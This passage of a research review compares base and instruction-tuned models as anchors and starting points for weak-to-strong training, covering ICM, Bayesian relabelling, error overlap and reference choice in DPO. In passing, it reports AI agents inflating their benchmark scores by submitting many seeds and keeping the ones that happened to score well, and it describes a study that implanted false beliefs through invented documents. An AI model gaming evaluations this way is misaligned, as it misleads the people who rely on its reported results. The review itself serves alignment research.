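| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

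On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the base model's own labels were almost as useful as true ones. But the researchers also tested the same base models with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised to make base models behave like assistants. Accuracy was close to guessing, at 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. An anchor based on the answers to one such prompt would therefore miss most of what the base model can contribute, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the base model contains very little knowledge.

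ICM also beat prompted chat models by a large margin, but the comparison is uneven. The base model had at least 2,000 unlabelled examples, a search, a rule against contradictions and then fine-tuning, while the chat model had only a prompt. A tuned model might improve just as much with the same help.

There is some evidence that a tuned model would improve. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) ran a related search with the tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on the questions in the search, and from roughly 30% to 40% on new questions. In early trials, the search sometimes settled on bad answers, so Qiu et al. drew half of the new answers using the original prompt. They compare this to a KL penalty, with the tuned model's initial behaviour as the anchor. They did not run the same search with a base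 model.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also applies ICM labels to an instruction-tuned chat model, by putting labelled examples in its prompt. It compares this with other prompts, including one without examples, one with true labels, and one with labels that are as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. A fair test of base against tuned models would need to run the same comparisons on both.

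The GPT-4o column in the table is a fairer test, because the students are identical and only the source of their labels differs. The base model's labels gave better results on all four tasks. The largest difference, nine percentage points, was on TruthfulQA, where a model that repeats popular falsehoods should do badly. One would expect this if training on approval had damaged GPT-4o's judgement of misconceptions.

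Other explanations are at least as plausible. GPT-4o is a different model from Llama and labelled each claim separately, taking the majority of ten answers, whereas ICM could use the constraint that two different answers to a question could not both be true. TruthfulQA is also an old public benchmark that may have been in Llama's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because the prompted base model did so badly, but ICM's search might bring out memorised answers that a single prompt does not.

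On Alpaca, the correct answer was defined as the majority view of four people, so being correct meant matching what people approved of. The base model's labels still taught the student to predict that majority better than single human judgements did. A base model can therefore learn a lot about what people approve of without preference tuning.

When the researchers replaced ICM's labels with randomly altered labels of equal accuracy, the models did substantially worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. But any errors left in those labels are likely to fit that understanding too, so a student anchored to the same model would have trouble detecting them.

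ICM fails when the base model has no information about what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented person's preference for poems that mention the sun, and it picked the preferred poem from a pair no more often than chance. A tuned anchor would fail too, because raters hadn't taught it this preference. But post-training does teach many preferences that matter to developers, such as how cautious an assistant should be.

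### An assistant trained on a base model's preferences

Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant. The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels.

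The two assistants scored similarly on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and the other did better on mathematics and code. The judge was the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus. It measures how well replies meet Anthropic's standards, so it could share any mistakes that human approval had introduced into those standards.

Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable to ICM. On RewardBench, which consists of pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, the ICM reward model averaged 79% accuracy, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, the human-labelled model reached 66%, while most of the others were near chance. Good human labels evidently added knowledge that the model lacked or brought out knowledge that ICM's search could not.

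### The base model as a prior

In Anthropic's contest between human and AI researchers, the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small tuned model. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies was better. Wen and colleagues report that two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

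Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap on a similar task with ordinary fine-tuning, so their poor result doesn't reflect a general limit of base students. The agents' scores are somewhat inflated, though, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to try many random seeds and keep the ones that happened to score well.

EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, is the most relevant of the agents' methods because it uses the frozen base model as an anchor. It has six steps:

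1. Ask the base model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies, and record its log-odds each time. Three prompts give six measurements.
2. For each pair, note the supervisor's confidence, the base model's average log-odds, how much those log-odds vary between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of example. Without any true labels, the method picks the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
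4. Combine the base model's belief with the weak label by Bayes' rule.
5. Adjust the confidence of the resulting labels and train the student on them.
6. Estimate the error rates again with the help of the student's predictions and recompute the labels, repeating the cycle once more.

Suppose the base model gives reply A a 75% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on pairs like this, the new probability for A is

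$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.4}{0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.6} = 0.67$$

so the student trains towards A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the student trains towards B.

This calculation is the product rule with a separate weight for each example instead of a single λ. The supervisor can therefore override the anchor on some kinds of question and not on others, which a single λ does not allow.

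The method cannot correct mistakes that the two models share. If the base model assigns the wrong reply a 70% probability and a supervisor that is usually 90% reliable also chooses it, the new label assigns it 95%. This agreement may also lead the method to treat the supervisor as more reliable.

Anthropic then tried the method on its own data, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a set of helpfulness comparisons. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels.

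Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the base model's knowledge because they only read the probabilities of the letters A and B. The ICM results support this, although they come from different data. A reward model trained on labels from a search with the base version of the same Claude model was 79% accurate on RewardBench. A tuned version would probably have produced clearer preferences with the same method, but some of that clarity could have been overconfidence.

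Weak predictions from the base model also caused problems when the researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks. One idea worked on both mathematics and code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's predictions before training were much weaker. A developer therefore needs to check how accurate the base model's predictions are on a new task before using them as a prior.

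### How much the supervisor's mistakes overlap with the student's

An anchor helps most when its mistakes differ from the supervisor's, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide a way to measure the difference. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

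$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, and they share many mistakes. The full version of κ uses the models' probabilities and also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

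Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more from weak labels on tasks where κ was lower (p < 0.01). This is a correlation, and the tasks differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that a student benefits from a supervisor whose knowledge complements its own.

Whether a base or a tuned anchor has the lower κ should depend on who supplies the labels. Small language models and large base models learn from similar text, so they may share misconceptions that post-training has removed from the tuned model. Human supervisors may share more mistakes with a tuned model, because people like them rewarded its answers. Most weak-to-strong experiments use small models as supervisors, so the anchor that does best in them could be the wrong choice for human labels.

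A developer can measure κ for both candidate models before training, using a few hundred questions with known answers. The developer also needs to consider accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has a κ near zero with every other model but would be a useless anchor.

Goel and colleagues also found that tuned models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and a relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy. This bias could affect a tuned anchor when it judges other models' replies. All nine judges were tuned, so this result doesn't show whether base models have the same bias. It is also hard to find differences among the strongest models, because models' mistakes have become more alike as their abilities have grown.

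### What the theory assumes about the weak labels

Several 2026 papers try to explain mathematically when weak-to-strong training works. Their assumptions matter here because errors that please people push many labels in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as random errors do.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* supports its simulations with tests on real language models. The researchers trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using weak labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Students from about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints beat it, until accuracy levelled off. The students' success closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the labelled concept from the pretrained model. Probe accuracy predicted success better than pretraining loss did.

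All these checkpoints were base models, so the experiment can't show whether post-training would help further. Running the same kind of probe on the base and tuned versions of a model would take little compute and could indicate which would make the better student, but no one has yet tested whether the probe predicts success for tuned models.

The paper's theorem describes a student that tries to learn a direction in a high-dimensional space. Its bound on the student's final squared distance from the truth includes the term

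$$\frac{2\varphi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where φ limits the supervisor's systematic bias and μ describes how strongly the training loss pulls the student towards the truth. Doubling φ makes this term four times as large. The theorem therefore allows for labels shaped by approval, but only if their bias is limited, and it predicts that they leave a lasting error.

It describes the starting model mainly by how close that model is to the truth. It doesn't distinguish a model that errs in the same direction as the supervisor from one that errs in a different direction. By this measure, a slightly more accurate tuned model would always look like the better start, even if it shared all its remaining errors with the supervisor.

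Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study small networks in which the reward is a sum of separate features, one for each task. Pretraining has already narrowed the possibilities for each feature to $s$ dimensions. With the weak model's labels, the student then needs only about $s^{3/2}$ examples to find the right direction, and it keeps most of what it had learned about other tasks.

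The proof assumes that the weak model's direction is almost exactly right. Its misalignment, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one, can be at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$. If $s$ is 100, the limit is about 0.1, ignoring constants. A supervisor that mixes correctness with pleasantness and is 30 degrees off has a misalignment of 0.13, which is too large. The result explains how a student can learn from a narrow but nearly correct supervisor, but it doesn't apply to a supervisor that has learned a substantially different goal.

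Qiu and colleagues come closest to a theoretical argument for a base anchor. They consider a learner that chooses a complete set of answers, aiming to match a few known answers, with a penalty for sets that are improbable under a prior model. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy in unlucky cases is highest when the prior has the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the natural choice of prior because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

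The theorem doesn't favour base models in itself. It requires a good approximation of the correct answers, whereas a base model approximates human text, which includes misconceptions. Suppose each question has one correct answer. The KL divergence is then minus the log of the probability that the prior gives to that answer. Three invented priors for yes-or-no questions show what this rewards:

| Prior | Probability given to the correct answer | Accuracy | Average KL divergence |
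|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.7 on 70% of questions, 0.4 on the rest | 70% | 0.52 |
| Tuned | 0.98 on 80% of questions, 0.02 on the rest | 80% | 0.80 |
| Tuned, with a temperature of 2.8 | 0.8 on 80% of questions, 0.2 on the rest | 80% | 0.50 |

By the theorem's criterion, the base model is a better anchor than the overconfident tuned model, but the tuned model is better once temperature scaling has corrected its confidence. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and Qiu and colleagues say that the best lower bound need not produce the best accuracy in practice. They did not compare their penalty with others.

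The closest experiment to a controlled comparison of base and tuned models tested base, chat and reasoning versions of Qwen3 as priors. Eight chatbots from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two replies they prefer, answered open-ended research questions. The Qwen3 models were then used to measure how probable each chatbot's answers were, taken together. Small versions of all three predicted the chatbots' LMArena ratings about equally well. As size increased, the base models improved fastest, followed by the reasoning models and then the chat models.

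Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that preference tuning breaks the link between coherence and accuracy, and that training on checkable tasks partly restores it. The experiment doesn't support this very well, since the ratings measure human approval, not accuracy. Taken at face value, the results show that the base models were better at predicting human approval. The chat models may also have assigned low probability to other developers' writing styles. The comparison involved only eight chatbots, used no weak labels, and trained no students.

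They suggest using a pretrained prior when the goal is truthfulness, and a model trained for safety when the goal is to discourage behaviour such as deception.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the starting model and the anchor separately, and repeat each combination with different kinds of weak label:

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Base, tuned |
| Anchor | None, base, tuned, tuned with temperature scaling |
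| Errors in the weak labels | Ordinary mistakes, mistakes that please evaluators |

That makes 16 combinations, or 80 training runs with five random seeds each. Wen and colleagues report that each run with Qwen3-4B-Base took less than two hours, so a similar model would need under 160 hours of training, plus the time to choose λ. Olmo 3 would be a good family to use because its developer has released the model and data from every stage.

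The labels are the hardest part. The researchers could start with claims whose truth they know and ask many people, under time pressure, which ones they accept. They would then make two sets of labels, each 75% correct. One set would mislabel claims that a small model gets wrong but most people judge correctly. The other would mislabel claims where most people prefer the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues have shown that labels of equal accuracy can produce very different students, so the two sets must be equally accurate. The claims should also be equally difficult for a student trained on correct labels. Otherwise, a difference between the sets might reflect difficulty rather than approval.

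Each anchor needs its own λ, chosen by the same procedure on the same small set of known answers. A shared λ would favour one anchor, because a tuned model's larger log-odds would give it more influence. The researchers should also measure both anchors' beliefs in the same way, using several prompts and both orders of the options, and report each anchor's accuracy before training. They could then tell a bad anchor from a good one whose beliefs they had failed to extract.

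Experiments comparing base and tuned students should compare their accuracy directly, because performance gap recovered (PGR) uses a different ceiling for each starting model. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the ceilings are 80% for a base student and 85% for a tuned one. If both students reach 74%, the base student's PGR is 0.70 and the tuned student's is 0.56. With 2,000 test questions and accuracies near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two students is about 1.3 percentage points if their errors are independent, so reliably detecting a one-point difference would take more questions.

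The other measurements are ECE on new questions and two tests of sycophancy. One would compare answers with and without a user's mistaken opinion in the prompt. The other would ask plainly about false claims that people like, to detect a lean that needs no cue. These are the most informative possible results:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The base anchor gives more accurate students with evaluator-pleasing errors, even after temperature scaling of the tuned anchor, and does about as well with ordinary errors | A base anchor, because the tuned anchor shares the evaluators' mistakes |
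| The tuned anchor gives more accurate students with both kinds of error | A tuned anchor, because its extra knowledge outweighs any shared mistakes |
| The base anchor wins only with evaluator-pleasing errors, and the tuned anchor wins with ordinary ones | A base anchor for human labels and a tuned anchor for labels from small models |
| The base anchor wins only until temperature scaling corrects the tuned one | A tuned anchor with corrected confidence |
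| The starting model changes the results much more than the anchor does | Choosing the starting model first, and treating the anchor as a minor setting |
| Accuracy is equal, but students with the base anchor are better calibrated and less sycophantic | A base anchor, unless it costs the student other useful behaviour |

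## Can a student start from one model and be anchored to another, or to both?

The student begins with the starting model's predictions, and the penalty pulls them toward the anchor's. Each of these two models can be base or instruction-tuned, so there are four pairings, and they behave differently from the first training step.

### The first training step

Take claim B from the earlier example. It is false, the base model gives it a probability of 0.55, the tuned model gives it 0.98, and the weak label correctly gives it 0.3. If training adjusts the student's log-odds to improve the objective behind the product rule, the gradient is

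$$p(1-p)\Bigl[\text{log-odds}(w) - \lambda\bigl(\text{log-odds}(p) - \text{log-odds}(a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

At the first step, $p$ is the starting model's probability. A positive value in the square brackets moves the student towards "true", and a negative one moves it towards "false". With λ = 1:

| Starting model | Anchor | KL penalty at the first step | Value in the brackets | Belief after full training |
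|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0 | −0.85 | 0.34 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0 | −0.85 | 0.95 |
| Tuned | Base | 0.50 | −4.54 | 0.34 |
| Base | Tuned | 1.08 | +2.84 | 0.95 |

When the student starts from the same model it is anchored to, the penalty and its gradient are both zero at first, so the first step depends only on the label. The tuned student still moves about 13 times more slowly than the base student, because the step scales with $p(1-p)$, which is 0.02 for the tuned student at a probability of 0.98 and 0.25 for the base student at 0.55. Ordinary cross-entropy on the labels doesn't have this factor, so it moves a confident student faster.

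If a tuned student has a base anchor, the anchor pulls strongly on it from the start of training. On claim B the overall pull is in the right direction, but four-fifths of it comes from the anchor and would be there without any labels. A base student with a tuned anchor starts out almost neutral but moves the wrong way, towards "true", because the anchor outweighs the correct label. This pairing mostly trains the base model to imitate the tuned one, so there is little reason to prefer it to starting from the tuned model.

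In this idealised case, the student's final belief depends only on the anchor. Real training usually stops earlier, so the final belief also depends partly on the starting model.

### Penalising only the label tokens

The table covers a single yes-or-no belief. A penalty on whole replies also includes differences in wording, layout and length, which add up over every token. Suppose a tuned student and its base anchor differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token. Over a 200-token reply, the penalty is 20 nats, compared with 0.50 for the disagreement about claim B. The developer would have to make λ very small to stop the student from reverting to the base model's style, and the anchor would then have almost no influence on the student's beliefs.

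The remedy is to compute the penalty only where the student gives its label:

$$\text{label penalty} = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{labels}} \tilde p(y) \log \frac{\tilde p(y)}{\tilde a(y)}$$

Here $\tilde p$ and $\tilde a$ are the student's and the anchor's rescaled label probabilities. The comparison uses only these probabilities, so the two models can have different prompts. For example, the student can get the question in a chat format while the base anchor gets it as plain text after a few worked examples.

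This works less well if the student reasons before it answers. The anchor judges the label less accurately on hard problems if it doesn't see the student's reasoning, but that reasoning may sway it, just as irrelevant arguments swayed Qwen2.5-7B's base model.

A label penalty also leaves the rest of the student's behaviour unprotected. A developer who starts from a tuned model could add a second penalty, towards that model, on ordinary conversations:

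$$\text{label loss} + \lambda_1 \, D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{labels}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{base}) + \lambda_2 \, D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{chat}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{tuned})$$

The base model then anchors the student's predictions on the task, and the tuned model anchors its conversational style and refusals. Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty for drifting from the tuned model can work with only a few hundred examples, though it may not protect much beyond the kinds of behaviour those examples cover. Using both penalties together seems to be untested on weak labels.

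### Changing the reference in preference tuning

Most of the evidence about separating the starting model from the anchor comes from preference tuning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the SFT checkpoint serves as both.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried other references. They trained two SFT models with DPO, using either the model itself or a stronger tuned model as the reference. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own:

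| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B (SFT) | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each student did best with a stronger reference from its own lineage (Tulu 2 7B comes from Llama 2). Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the strongest model in the study, but Mistral did slightly worse with it than with its own SFT checkpoint. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the student. The best penalty coefficient rose from 0.01 or 0.02 with the student's own checkpoint to 1.0 with the better reference, so using one coefficient for every reference could easily have made the wrong one look best.

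The base and tuned versions of one model share their architecture and nearly all their training, so either is probably compatible enough to serve as an anchor. But this study measured quality with a GPT-4 judge, tested two small models, and did not use a base model as a reference.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often three versions of Llama-3-8B gave the rejected response in a preference dataset a higher probability than the preferred one. The versions were the base model, an SFT model and a model tuned with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The stronger versions made this error less often, but even the SimPO model made it on about 45% of the pairs. This result favours tuned references for predicting preferences, but it doesn't show which version has more knowledge.

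Chen and colleagues found that DPO tends to leave pairs in the wrong order when the reference disagrees with the label. Yuan and colleagues fix this by ignoring the reference for those pairs. Suppose the reference favours the rejected response by 3 in log-odds and the student now favours it by 1. With a coefficient of 1, DPO gives this pair a training weight of 0.12, while their method gives it 0.73. Across their tests, their method improved on DPO by an average of 41% in relative terms.

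With weak labels, the same change would remove the anchor where it is needed. When the label is wrong and the reference model is right, the student would train six times as hard on the mistake.

### Resetting or dropping the reference

Another approach replaces the reference during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning with a penalty towards a fixed base model can get stuck. In their example, the base model gives the best response at least about one time in six. Training first shifts probability to responses that are good but not the best, so the average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare. Recovering it can then take exponentially many steps. A strong penalty would prevent this but also keep the student far from the best result.

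One solution is to train the student briefly under a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model, make the current student the new reference, and repeat. Each round is a small, safe improvement, and together they can reach the best response. Some versions of DeepSeek's and other developers' methods already reset the reference this way.

The problem can't arise on a label with two options, because the average reward can rise only if the better-rewarded option becomes more likely. Resetting also undoes the anchoring. Under the product rule, every round adds the label's log-odds again, so after $n$ rounds

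$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \text{log-odds}(a) + \tfrac{n}{\lambda}\,\text{log-odds}(w)$$

On claim A, where the weak label is wrongly 0.7, a student that begins with the base anchor ends the first round at 0.50, the second at 0.70 and the third at 0.84. A student that begins with the tuned anchor, which is at a confident 0.02, still passes 0.5 in the fifth round, reaching 0.59. Resetting the anchor helps when the reward is trustworthy and good responses are hard to find. With weak labels, the difficulty is instead that the reward is unreliable.

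Dropping the reference removes a source of stability as well as a source of bias. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral on its own probabilities without a reference, it scored 12.84 instead of DPO's 16.25, and its answers were twice as long. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, which reports an individual researcher's small tests on Qwen3-8B, suggested that a sycophantic reference preserves sycophancy inside the student, because a probe for it still worked after DPO but not after SimPO. The researcher's later test, *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, went against this, since the probe also failed after IPO, which kept the same reference. IPO also cut accuracy on plain questions from 62% to 47%.

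### Anchoring to both models at once

A developer who can't decide between the anchors can penalise the student for moving away from either. Give the base model a share $\alpha$ of the penalty and the tuned model the rest. Each KL divergence is an average of $\log p$ minus the log of the anchor's probability, so the two terms merge:

$$\alpha D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, a_{\text{base}}) + (1-\alpha) D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, a_{\text{tuned}}) = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[\log p - \log\bigl(a_{\text{base}}^{\,\alpha}\, a_{\text{tuned}}^{\,1-\alpha}\bigr)\bigr]$$

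Apart from a constant, this is the penalty for a single anchor, the weighted geometric mean of the two models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the result for any number of references. For a yes-or-no question, the combined log-odds are simply the weighted average:

$$\text{log-odds}(a) = \alpha\,\text{log-odds}(a_{\text{base}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{log-odds}(a_{\text{tuned}})$$

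On claim B, the log-odds are 0.20 for the base model and 3.89 for the tuned one. With equal weights they average 2.05, a probability of 0.89. The correct weak label then subtracts 0.85, which leaves the student at 0.77, still wrong. To bring it below 0.5, the base model's share has to satisfy

$$0.20\,\alpha + 3.89\,(1-\alpha) < 0.85$$

which requires a share above about 0.82. These are the student's beliefs about both claims, with λ = 1:

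| Base model's share | Claim A (false, weak label 0.7) | Claim B (false, weak label 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A share of 0.9 gets both claims right, while the base model alone leaves the student at 0.50 on claim A. A small amount of the tuned model can therefore help, but even with equal weights, the model with the larger log-odds dominates the average. Applying temperature scaling before combining the models reduces this problem. At the temperature of 4.6 used earlier, equal weights put the student at 0.42 on claim B, but claim A goes back to 0.50 because scaling also removes the tuned model's useful confidence.

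In the idealised formula for preference tuning, the tuned model is the base model multiplied by an approval term, so the combined anchor keeps all of the base model and a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the approval term. Merging the two models' weights is meant to reach a similar compromise, but its effect on any one belief is hard to predict. The effect of averaging their log-odds can be calculated exactly, and the two models need only the same list of labels.

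A geometric mean is also close to zero when either model gives an answer a probability close to zero, so adding a second anchor can make an answer harder to learn than it was with the first anchor alone. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary average, which doesn't have this problem. On claim B, the equally weighted average of the two anchors is 0.77, and the averaging rule with λ = 1 then puts the student at 0.53. Giving the base model a weight above 0.65 would be enough to correct the student.

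Experiments with several references have been discouraging. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict which response people prefer. They used seven references from five families, one at a time and in combinations with various weights. On one dataset, six of the seven single references beat every combination. On the other, only one combination beat the single references, by a margin that could be noise, and some combinations failed because their gradients became invalid.

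Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that one reference is enough and that the choice of reference hardly matters, because its main role is to keep the text coherent. Liu and colleagues found that the choice mattered a good deal, but they used larger students and trained them for longer. Neither study used deliberately weak labels, so there were fewer mistakes for a reference to correct. All seven of Wu and Echarghaoui's references were tuned models, and their combinations used approximations instead of the exact geometric mean. Their results are a reason to try a single anchor first, but they don't show whether a base model and its own tuned version would work well together.

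### Training the base model and moving the change

A developer can also use both models without a KL penalty towards either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, do this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the new data.
2. Subtract its original weights from its new ones, which leaves the change that training made.
3. Add that change to the tuned model's weights.

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{base, trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

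This is possible because post-training changes the weights very little. For Llama-3.1-8B, the total difference between the base and instruction-tuned weights is 1.6% of their combined size. With 2,000 training examples, the method raised the average scores of seven instruction-tuned models on 19 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Directly fine-tuning those models lowered the average scores of four of them.

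Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, add guidance from the tuned model. They train the base model on the same kind of data, but multiply the loss on each token by the probability that the tuned model gives to it, so tokens the tuned model finds implausible count for little. These are average scores on five mathematics tests after training on 2,000 worked solutions:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
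|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, unchanged | 16.8% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuning the tuned model directly | 8.9% | 21.2% |
| Shadow-FT | 18.0% | 38.0% |
| GIFT, guided by the base model | not reported | 41.0% |
| GIFT, guided by the tuned model | 22.0% | 42.9% |

Shadow-FT made the stronger Qwen model worse, so moving a weight change from one model to another isn't always safe. The last two rows of the table come close to a direct comparison of base and tuned models as guides, and the tuned model did better by 1.9 points. However, the guide was used only to weight the training text, which consisted of reference solutions rather than weak labels.

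The tuned model's confidence could be a problem with weak labels. If the labels in the two-claim example were plain answers, the supervisor would wrongly label claim A "true" and correctly label claim B "false". The tuned model gives each of these answers a probability of 0.02, so GIFT would give both almost no weight. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.45, so using it instead would give the correct label one and a half times the weight of the wrong one.

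Moving the change may also do little to correct the tuned model's mistakes. Suppose the change shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both models. Training a base student with a base anchor lowers its log-odds on claim B by 0.85. The same shift lowers the tuned model's probability from 0.98 to 0.95, which is where it would have ended up as its own anchor. The base model has shaped what the student learned from the labels, but the final model still has its beliefs from post-training. Real networks won't follow this rule exactly, and measuring how far they depart from it would be a useful first test.

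The method can transfer false beliefs. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) taught models false beliefs by training them on invented documents. They compared training the tuned model directly with training the base model and moving the change to the tuned model. On how strongly Qwen3-14B adopted five false claims, the moved change scored 82 out of 100 and direct training scored 93. The tuned model's existing knowledge therefore did little to block the false claims, and errors learned from weak labels might transfer just as well.

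Moving the change did much less damage to unrelated beliefs than direct training did. In a related experiment, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company from *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real after direct training, compared with 18% with the moved change and 3% in the original model. With Olmo 3, the advantage held whether Nutter and colleagues added the change to the SFT, DPO or final checkpoint, so a developer could train once and reuse the result. A weak-to-strong student might likewise learn its task while keeping more of what post-training taught it.

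The choice of base checkpoint also matters. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on mathematics and added each resulting change in weights to the finished base model. The finished model scored 65.5% on school mathematics before any change was added. The change from a checkpoint halfway through mid-training raised this to 77.1%, slightly more than training the finished model directly. The change from just before mid-training raised it to only 70.3%, and the change from early in pretraining lowered it to 19.6%. A developer who trains on a checkpoint from before mid-training to avoid the instruction data may therefore lose part of what the student learned when moving the change to the tuned model.
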